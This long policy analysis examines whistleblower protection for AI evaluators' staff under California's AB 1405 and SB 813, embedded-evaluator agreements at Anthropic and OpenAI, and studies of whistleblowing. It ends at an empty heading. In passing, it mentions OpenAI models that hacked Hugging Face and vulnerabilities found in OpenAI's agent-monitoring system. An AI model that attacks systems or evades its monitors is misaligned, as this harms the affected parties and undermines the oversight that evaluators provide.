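The whistleblower clause was already in AB 1405 when Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), keeps it almost unchanged as section 11549.83(g) of the Government Code. A registered auditor may not:

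- stop an employee from taking information to the Labor Commissioner or the attorney general, or from reporting misconduct through the registry's website, "including through terms and conditions of employment";
- retaliate against an employee for making such a disclosure or report.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows the auditor is breaking AB 1405.

Other parts of the bill changed more. The middle column of the table follows *AB 1405* (2025), the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's analysis for a July 2025 hearing.

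| Subject | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on silencing or punishing employees | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to keep the developer's information confidential | Yes, with exceptions | None |
| Express ban on knowing misrepresentation in an audit report | Yes | None |
| Taking a job with the audited company | Not for 12 months after the audit | Not while taking part in the audit |
| Audits covered | Those a state statute requires | Those that assess controls needed to comply with state law |
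| Registration required from | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2029 |

California laws generally take effect on January 1 of the following year, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), so the whistleblower clause should take effect on January 1, 2027. But it binds only "registered" auditors, so it will bind nobody until an auditor registers, and the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2029, to open the registry. Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track both laws, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), so the registry could open sooner.

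### The confidentiality duty that disappeared

Under the 2025 bill, an auditor could disclose a client's confidential information without the client's written permission only in specific situations. It could do so to obey a subpoena, defend itself if the client sued, or answer an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator. It could share the information when consulting another enrolled auditor, undergoing peer review, or showing its files to someone buying its practice. It could also make any disclosure that state or federal law specifically permitted.

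These exceptions would have let an auditor answer a regulator's questions but not volunteer information. If the nonprofit in the imaginary case had been an enrolled auditor, it would have needed another law that specifically allowed it to tell the attorney general about the developer's false report.

The final version of AB 1405 has no confidentiality duty, so the law itself does not stop an auditor from going to the authorities. The auditor's contract with the developer may still do so, and AB 1405 does not override it. The agency could also bring back a confidentiality duty, because it can adopt further standards of professional conduct for registered auditors. Accountants already have such a duty in their professional code.

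The whistleblower clause overrides some promises between an auditor and its staff. For example, a nonprofit auditor could not use an employment contract to stop a researcher from reporting the nonprofit's misconduct to the attorney general. The clause has no exception for trade secrets, unlike the similar rule in section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

An agreement the researcher signed directly with the developer is a harder case, because the clause restrains only the auditor. If the nonprofit made signing it a condition of the job, the researcher could argue that the nonprofit was preventing reports through the terms of employment. That argument might stop the nonprofit from disciplining the researcher, but it would not clearly stop the developer from suing.

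### What the clause adds

In 2025 a coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill's whistleblower provisions duplicated existing protections and would cause confusion. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization also recorded its concern that the bill could expose sensitive business information.

The coalition was largely right about retaliation. Section 1102.5 already protects an employee who tells a government agency about a violation of state law, and it lets the employee sue. AB 1405 does not let the employee sue or provide for back pay or reinstatement. Under the bill, the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor a chance to correct or contest the violation. If the auditor is a licensed accounting firm, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

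AB 1405 creates new legal duties for AI auditors, which gives employees new violations to report. A registered auditor must give the audited company a report containing the results, the evidence for them and any important gaps in the auditor's access. If the audit covers the company's own safety protocols, the auditor must also report whether the company followed them. The auditor must exercise independent judgment and may not take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

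These rules address evaluators' fear of losing access to models. In a CalMatters story, Bauer-Kahan asked, "what are you avoiding saying in order to continue to gain access and contracts?" Before AB 1405, an evaluator might not have broken any law by leaving a bad result out of a private report to a developer. Now, a registered auditor that left such a result out of a covered audit would commit a violation, which an employee could report.

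Removal from the registry could be a heavier penalty than the $10,000 maximum under section 1102.5, because unregistered organizations will be barred from conducting covered audits starting in 2029. The threat of removal could deter retaliation, but it could also discourage an employee who wants a single bad audit corrected without forcing the evaluator to close.

AB 1405 does not restrain the audited company. A developer could respond to an employee's report by canceling the evaluator's contract or ending its access to models, and neither the employee nor the evaluator would have a claim under AB 1405.

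### Is an unpaid capability test an audit?

Under AB 1405, an AI auditor can be an individual, a partnership or a corporation that assesses AI "on behalf of a third party". Most nonprofits are corporations, so their legal form should not exclude them. Unpaid work should also qualify, because the definition does not mention money and the registration rule applies to anyone who offers, sells or *conducts* a covered audit.

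The words "on behalf of a third party" are less clear. If the developer asked the nonprofit to test its model, the nonprofit was probably working on the developer's behalf. If the nonprofit proposed the test as part of its own research, it could argue that it was working for itself or for the public. The answer might depend on the wording of the access agreement.

The definition of a "covered AI audit" is a bigger obstacle, because such an audit must assess "internal controls, processes, or systems" that are necessary to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon measures the model rather than the developer's controls.

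The same experiment could qualify if it had a different purpose. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Suppose a developer's framework promises that, before release, the model will have safeguards that block help with biological weapons. An evaluator hired to check those safeguards would be assessing a system that the developer needs in order to comply with state law.

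*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines auditing as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. Checking a developer's published result might meet that definition, but measuring a model's abilities for research would not.

The test in the hypothetical case was for a dangerous capability, so it was probably not a covered audit. The nonprofit might still register because it does other work that qualifies, and the whistleblower clause would then apply to all its employees. But the clause would protect them only when they reported breaches of AB 1405, and most of that law's rules concern covered audits, so a badly run capability test would usually not be a breach.

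An evaluator that wants to avoid the registry therefore has a reason to call its work research. If the work is actually a covered audit, the evaluator breaks AB 1405 by not registering, but the whistleblower clause does not bind it. An employee who reported the violation would have to rely on section 1102.5.

### Freelance auditors

AB 1405 does not define "employee". Section 2775 of the Labor Code presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves otherwise, but it does not automatically apply because AB 1405 is in the Government Code. A court might instead use an older test based mainly on how much the auditor controls the work.

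The rest of the law suggests that the legislature chose the word "employee" deliberately. The conflict-of-interest rules apply to "an individual" who conducts an audit, which includes a freelancer, while the whistleblower clause protects only "an employee". A truly independent specialist hired by an auditing firm for one project would probably have to follow the conflict rules but would not be protected by the clause. The same person might still count as an employee under section 1102.5, where the presumption does apply.

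A freelancer may count as an auditor, since the definition includes "a person". A self-employed expert who conducts covered audits for developers would have to register but would have no employer for the clause to restrain. The freelance tester in the imaginary case probably does not conduct such audits and gains nothing from AB 1405.

Any individual, including a freelancer, can use the registry's website to report a registered auditor's misconduct. The agency must keep the report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, and share it with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. AB 1405 protects only employees from retaliation and does not promise anonymity.

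### SB 813 and independent verification organizations

SB 813 fits nonprofit evaluators better than AB 1405 does, but it has no whistleblower clause. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines AI auditors to expressly include nonprofits and academic institutions. An independent verification organization (IVO) is an auditor that the state has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems or models. That work is close to what METR and similar evaluators do.

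The legislature narrowed this bill too. The 2025 version would have presumed in court that certified developers had taken reasonable care. The June 2026 version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyzes, was titled after a proposed state commission on AI safety standards. The final law gives the proposed commission's work to the Government Operations Agency and treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. It does not require any developer to hire an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who introduced the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

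The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for designating IVOs and revoking their designation. It must consider whether an applicant manages conflicts of interest and remains free of the assessed company's control, "including, as appropriate, through contractual safeguards". An IVO may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the results.

That last rule does not fully address how nonprofits depend on developers. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to investigate the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face. A developer could provide such access with no conditions in the contract, then refuse it next time. The agency would have to decide whether an evaluator that cannot work without free access is independent enough.

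The agency could use its rules to protect staff. When deciding whether to end an IVO's designation, it must consider conduct that calls the IVO's integrity or objectivity into question. Firing an employee for objecting to a false report would be a good example. The agency could also ask applicants for a whistleblower policy, or for contracts with developers that allow reports to the authorities, though SB 813 requires neither.

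SB 813 also does not give the state an IVO's test results. An IVO's yearly report covers its methods, governance and funding, and the IVO may redact trade secrets and information that affects public safety. By contrast, the draft Great American AI Act in Congress would let licensed auditors refer a developer's violations to prosecutors.

An IVO that conducts covered audits will have to register under AB 1405 from 2029, and the law's whistleblower clause will then apply to it. If the agency designates IVOs in 2028 but the registry doesn't open until its deadline, IVO staff will have no protection under either law for up to a year.

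### The governor's expert group

In September 2026 Newsom also issued an executive order on AI safety and assembled four experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford, to advise on changes to state law. They were to consider whether to require evaluators embedded in the companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit, according to the CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost.

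The Government Operations Agency consulted them on a report that Newsom released on November 18. It recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". The state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI systems' ability to design their successors.

The Governor of California's list of main recommendations does not include embedded evaluators or protection for evaluators' staff. The list is a summary, so the omission does not show that the full report rejected either idea. Evaluators would need continuing access to test models at every stage of development, and embedding staff is one way to provide it.

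Mandatory testing could help evaluators' staff even without a new whistleblower clause. If state law required a capability test, a registered auditor could more easily treat the test as part of a legal compliance audit, and AB 1405's rules would be more likely to apply. A developer would also find it harder to shut out every evaluator, though it could still replace one it disliked unless the law let the state choose the evaluator or limited the reasons for dismissing one.

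The recommendations have no legal force. Newsom has presented them as a blueprint for legislation (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on a bill after taking office in January 2027 (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*). The legislature could use that bill to restore the clause on evaluators' contracts that it deleted from SB 53.

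### The nonprofit researcher after 2029

In the imaginary case, the nonprofit ran its test honestly and the developer lied about the result. AB 1405 would not help the researcher report that lie, even if the nonprofit were registered, because the nonprofit did nothing wrong. The researcher would still rely on section 1102.5 for protection against the nonprofit and would still have no clear claim against the developer.

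Suppose instead that in 2029 the developer hires the registered nonprofit to check whether the model's safeguards meet the developer's published framework. The model fails, and the nonprofit's director removes the failure from the audit report to avoid losing future work. The researcher could then report the director's decision to the attorney general under AB 1405, even if the employment contract prohibited it. If the nonprofit fired the researcher for doing so, the state could remove the nonprofit from the registry, and the researcher could sue under section 1102.5.

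The attorney general is the best recipient if both organizations are at fault. The researcher could use one report to describe both the nonprofit's altered audit, which AB 1405 covers, and the developer's false public statement, which section 1102.5 covers. The Labor Commissioner and the registry's website are better suited to complaints about the nonprofit alone.

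## Embedded evaluators and their agreements, autumn 2026

The heads of several companies called for embedded evaluators in September 2026, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and OpenAI had their first arrangements in place by mid-November. No law required developers to admit evaluators to their offices that autumn, so what an embedded evaluator may disclose depends mostly on a contract with the developer.

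### The conditions evaluators asked for

On September 18 more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, all in a personal capacity, included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a member of METR's policy staff and the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. They had five demands:

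- Evaluators should be independent. Developers should not own them, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
- Developers should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence. Developers should narrow their non-disclosure agreements, and any redaction process should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security and customers' data.
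- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after such a finding.
- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of a developer's highly privileged employees.

The fourth demand comes closest to whistleblower protection, but it covers only retaliation by the developer, so it would not help a researcher whose own employer suppressed a finding. The letter also asks that evaluators be free to contact developers' boards and "other privileged oversight bodies", a phrase that might include regulators but does not name them.

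### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR's staff had begun working with employee-like access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

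METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up any right to block them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

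These terms are a large change. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review it had agreed to write under the old terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole text or redact any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed those powers and reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that the reviewers' conclusions had not changed.

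A second METR review, published on November 5, shows what an organization's right to publish can achieve. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an internal version of the report that was less certain. The internal central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the internal figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

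The discrepancy was much milder than in the imaginary case, since Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate. But METR could make the comparison only because it had read the internal report, and the public learned of the discrepancy only because METR was able to publish.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its program on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

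Apollo Research has the most detailed public terms on conversations with company staff. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

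Transluce has agreed to six weeks on site at OpenAI, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not "employee-like". Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. It has editorial control over its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take concerns directly to that committee.

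METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of its findings.

| Arrangement | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic, old terms | Any part, or the whole review | METR disclosed the veto and that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
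| METR at Anthropic, new terms | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Whether a redaction was justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, and employees' statements that nobody has confirmed | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

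In the imaginary case, terms like Transluce's would stop the nonprofit from publishing the failed test before the model is released, when the warning would be most useful. The committee would receive the result, but the public and the authorities would not.

### The right to publish and the right to report

All these publication rights belong to organizations. Suppose the nonprofit researcher is embedded with the developer on the terms METR has at Anthropic. The nonprofit could announce that the model had failed. If its director decided not to, perhaps from honest doubt about the test or to protect its relationship with the developer, the agreement would not give the researcher the right to publish instead. The researcher would need a statute or a separate contract term that gives individuals the right to report to the authorities.

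The terms described for METR's, Apollo's and Transluce's work cover publication, redaction and disputes. Transluce's announcement includes no term on reports to authorities. The agreements may still allow such reports, because a full contract can contain exceptions that a summary leaves out.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers, written before the embedded program. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. The tester must hold all of it "in strict confidence". One excerpt ends the duty after two years for everything except trade secrets, by which time a disclosure would be far too late to stop a release.

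The same excerpt allows disclosures "required by law or court order". This would cover a response to a subpoena but not a voluntary report to California's attorney general, because no law obliges the tester to make one. The excerpts contain no exception for voluntary reports. Even when disclosure is compelled, the tester must try to limit what it reveals and allow OpenAI to take part in the proceeding. The SEC's rule and the federal trade secret immunity would still give an individual some protection, but a researcher who read only the contract would not know that.

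Embedded staff may also be unsure whether they can use a developer's internal channels. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy forbids retaliation, recognizes a right to report to government agencies, and provides an anonymous hotline, but it describes these as rights of *employees*. Evaluators may not be covered even if they have similar access to employees, so an agreement would have to specify whether the policy applies to them.

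A developer's employees may also need protection when they want to tell an evaluator about a danger. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that, under Apollo's terms, if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could expose the employee. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Anthropic's terms are more open, but SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom a covered employee can safely report. Even an employee whom Anthropic encourages to talk to evaluators may therefore lack statutory protection.

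Embedding may help evaluators' staff argue that section 806 protects them. The *Anthony* test requires a contractor's employee to be working in effect as the public company's own employee, and a METR researcher with a desk and a laptop at Anthropic comes closer to meeting it than someone who tests a model remotely. But METR decides what its researchers conclude, and a court might find that this independence defeats the argument. The claim would in any case be against METR.

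### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath agreement

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, had already shown how a promise of confidentiality can bind an organization and mislead people who work with it. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, written with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, but the first versions of Epoch's paper mentioned neither fact.

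Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support on December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent on the benchmark, far above earlier models. Many contributors had not known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch had told only some of them that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing its source of funding or OpenAI's access to the problems until around o3's launch. He accepted that Epoch should have made the deal conditional on being open with the mathematicians. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch then published an account of who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It also withheld the solutions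 to about 50 problems so it could test OpenAI's models independently.

There is no evidence that OpenAI broke a law or trained on the problems, and the benchmark was not a safety test. A member of Epoch's staff who thought the mathematicians deserved to know would have had little help from any of the American statutes, because the secrecy was not obviously illegal or dangerous and the mathematicians were private individuals, so only a better contract could have solved the problem.

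### Losing access without losing a job

A developer can punish an evaluator without dismissing anyone or breaking an agreement. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. If OpenAI disliked the first report, it could let the talks fail. It could also refuse Transluce's requests for more access during the pilot. Transluce has said it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so a refusal would at least be public.

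OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but the same power could let a developer exclude a known whistleblower while continuing to work with their employer. The developer could call the person a confidentiality risk, which would give the employer a reason to assign the next project to someone else.

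The evaluator generally has no claim for any of this under American employment law, although the EU Directive may offer one and the July 2026 proposals to Congress would create one.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares METR's researchers to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. In such a small field, a researcher who reports a developer may lose friendships and future jobs in ways that no statute would recognize as retaliation.

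METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so losing one developer's cooperation would not bankrupt it. Anthropic has also publicly committed to independent evaluation and signed a White House accord on the subject, so it would have to explain why if it expelled METR after a critical report. The need to explain restrains Anthropic only if METR is free to say that its access has ended and what happened beforehand.

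Evaluators can also lose their contacts inside a developer. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. They disputed this and warned of a chilling effect on employees, Dent (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The public evidence does not settle who is right or show that OpenAI was punishing anyone for helping evaluators.

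### Why developers want confidentiality

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI says that non-disclosure agreements let it share more with testers, and that it reviews their publications for accuracy as well as confidentiality. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also asks in its September principles for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

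The last request is sometimes easy to defend. In October a METR employee and a colleague from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Publishing these before OpenAI could fix them would have been reckless.

But these reasons for controlling publication apply much less to a confidential report to an official, who does not compete with the developer and can often keep the information secret. A delay for repairs also makes little sense when the problem is a false public statement, which the developer could correct quickly.

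### Terms that could protect a reporter

The most useful term would be an exception for lawful reports. Under it, neither the access agreement nor any promise an embedded person signs could prevent the evaluator or its staff from giving a government authority information about a suspected violation of law or a serious danger. The exception should cover voluntary reports and should not require anyone to warn the developer first. California's July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have imposed part of this by law. Developers would lose little by accepting the term, because several statutes already stop them from enforcing silence against individuals in some of these situations.

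The agreement should also state that individual staff can enforce the exception. Staff are usually not parties to the agreement, and a court might otherwise hold that the right belongs only to the evaluator, which could decline to use it. The term would still not bind the evaluator as an employer. To bind itself, the evaluator would have to put a similar exception in its own employment contracts and promise not to punish people who rely on it.

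Evaluators could give each embedded researcher the relevant terms before work begins, since staff cannot use an exception they have never seen. They could also provide a list of authorities and the evidence each may lawfully receive. The case of the FrontierMath contributors shows why outside specialists should get the same notice. Under OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, the terms of an agreement are confidential, so the evaluator would need to negotiate permission to share them.

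Limits on termination are harder to draft. An agreement could allow the developer to end access early only for listed reasons, such as a security breach, and require it to give those reasons in writing. The same rule could apply to removing an individual from the team. The remedy matters as much as the rule, because courts usually compensate a breach of contract with money, and a nonprofit that was never paid would struggle to prove a financial loss. A right to finish the assessment and publish it would be worth more to the nonprofit than a claim for damages.

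None of this obliges a developer to sign another agreement. A minimum length of several years would reduce the problem, since an evaluator on a six-week pilot has to negotiate again almost as soon as it has published. Developers may resist long commitments to organizations they have barely worked with, and evaluators that insist on every term may lose the agreement to a competitor that accepts fewer.

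### Evaluators' own whistleblower policies

An evaluator does not need a developer's consent to protect its own staff from retaliation by the evaluator. In the United States, larger nonprofits must report on Form 990, their annual tax return, whether they have a written whistleblower policy. Federal tax law does not require such a policy, but the answer is public. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, and METR's income is high enough to require the full form. Apollo and Goodfire are companies and do not file it.

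A prospective embedded researcher would learn very little from a "yes" on the form. The tax agency's instructions describe a policy that encourages staff to report illegal practices or violations of the *organization's* own policies. A nonprofit could truthfully answer "yes" with a policy that covers embezzlement and expenses but not what staff may do when a developer lies. The form does not require the policy's text. The answers are also slow to appear, because a nonprofit that uses the calendar year as its tax year can, with an extension, file its 2026 return as late as November 2027.

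A policy for this work would have to let researchers report to someone other than the director, such as a board member with no ties to developers. It would also have to say that the evaluator's confidentiality rules do not apply to lawful reports to the authorities, and that the evaluator will not move a researcher off a project because a developer objects to such a report. The evaluator could lose its access by keeping that last promise, so the promise is most useful if the board makes it before anyone needs it.

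## The channels in use, and whether protection works

No published figures show how many people have used the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool, the California attorney general's hotline or the incident portal at California's Office of Emergency Services (OES). There is also no well-known case of an evaluator's employee reporting a developer through any of them. Most evidence on whether protection encourages people to report therefore comes from other industries.

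### What is known about use

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains who can report and how, but doesn't give the number of reports received. A similar tool for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, received 20 reports in 2024, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. If the AI tool attracts similar numbers, a year without a report from an evaluator's staff would not be surprising, because evaluators employ far fewer people than developers.

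From 2027, California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services (OES) must publish anonymized yearly summaries, as the security company ObjectSecurity notes. The attorney general's summary will count reports from "covered employees", a group that probably excludes evaluators' staff. OES will summarize the incidents it has reviewed, but it does not have to review reports from the public. A report by an evaluator's employee might therefore appear in neither summary.

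At least one public accusation under SB 53 came from outside the industry. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken the law when it released its Astra models. The group said OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can notice that a promised document is missing, but it takes someone who has seen the test results to tell that a published one is false, as in the imaginary case.

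The silence from evaluators' staff is hard to interpret. They may fear for their jobs or their employer's access to models. They may not know that the channels exist, or that outsiders can use them. They may have found nothing that a developer was hiding. Some may also have reported through a confidential channel, which leaves no public trace if it works.

A survey of evaluators' staff could help separate fear from ignorance, but there appears to be none. The nearest substitute is AIWI's 2025 survey of insiders at frontier AI companies. AIWI, which campaigns for dedicated channels, quotes two anonymous respondents who wanted one. One of them wanted people to feel certain that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate". The quotes are evidence that some insiders were unsure of their position, but AIWI gives no sample size or percentages with them to show how many.

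Companies' internal channels are also hard to assess. In late 2025, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy, although Anthropic was about to follow, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI had not committed to publishing how many reports it received or what came of them. Its channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

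### How agreements deter people

In *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, examined why private-sector workers hesitate to contact the authorities. GAO interviewed officials at four agencies and representatives of six organizations that advise whistleblowers or employers. It chose both groups for their relevant experience, so their answers are informed opinion and don't measure how often agreements silence people.

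Most of the specialists said broad or unclear non-disclosure agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because the people who signed them may not know they are unenforceable. Some also mentioned the cost of a lawyer. One said blacklisting across a whole field could worry people more than retaliation by their own employer. That fear would make sense in an industry as small as AI testing.

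The most direct evidence came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Its officials said that some people had refused or limited their cooperation with investigations because of an agreement. Others answered questions only after notifying the company under investigation, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. The FTC's competition staff had said publicly in 2023 that contract terms that impede its investigations are unenforceable. OpenAI's 2025 terms for outside testers raise a similar problem, because they give the company a role in any proceeding that compels disclosure.

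These accounts support Gitau and colleagues' argument that a non-waiver clause may act too late, since people were obeying terms they could probably have ignored. An anti-impediment rule at least lets an agency punish the company that wrote the terms. The SEC brought 11 cases against people or companies that impeded whistleblowers in the 2024 fiscal year, the most in any year since the program began in 2011. GAO did not measure whether those cases led more people to report.

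### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what had motivated or deterred people who came forward. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases dated from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. When some cases lacked evidence on a point, they gave a range.

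| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organization that did wrong | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Held a grudge | At least 33% |
| Feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organization, and at least 83 percent made their final report to someone outside it. Retaliation included unjust dismissal in 20 to 30 percent of cases, and four people received death threats.

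Beri and Baker conclude that protection could make people significantly more likely to report. Their sample cannot test this because it contains only people who reported and succeeded, leaving out those whom fear kept silent and those whose reports achieved nothing. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, along with the small sample and its bias toward famous cases. The doubts about whether anyone would act still suggest that a law would leave a common deterrent in place if it protected a report but sent it to an office unable to use it.

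The study also includes almost no one in an evaluator's position. Only two of the whistleblowers were certainly outsiders: Erin Brockovich, who investigated water pollution by a utility company, and Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

Beri and Baker also recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the SEC does, but suggest that people who already have strong incentives to report wrongdoing, such as auditors, might not qualify equally. Evaluators' staff could fall into that group, although their incentives may be weaker than their job description implies because their employers depend on free access.

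### Where the 40 percent figure comes from

Campaigners often cite a more striking statistic. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowers uncover 40 percent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits, citing a 2018 law review article by Sonia Katyal. The numbers appear to come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2016 *Report to the Nations*, a survey in which fraud examiners described 2,410 cases they had investigated. Tips uncovered 39.1 percent of those frauds, and internal audits uncovered 16.5 percent.

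Tips include more than whistleblowers' reports. Only about half of the tips came from known employees, and those tips made up about a fifth of all cases. The rest came from customers, suppliers, anonymous sources and others.

The survey also concerned fraud against the organization, such as an employee stealing from an employer, which a company usually wants to hear about. In the imaginary case, the developer itself is the wrongdoer and would rather nobody received the report. The survey did not compare workers who had legal protection with workers who did not, either. It supports the modest claim that people often notice things that formal checks miss, but it contains no estimate of how many dangerous AI models whistleblowers would expose.

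*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds by large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them and auditors 10 percent. In health care, where employees can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, employees exposed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs from other industries in many ways. But the gap is better evidence for rewards than any of these studies provides for a ban on retaliation. Neither SB 53 nor the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers a reward.

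### Can the recipients act?

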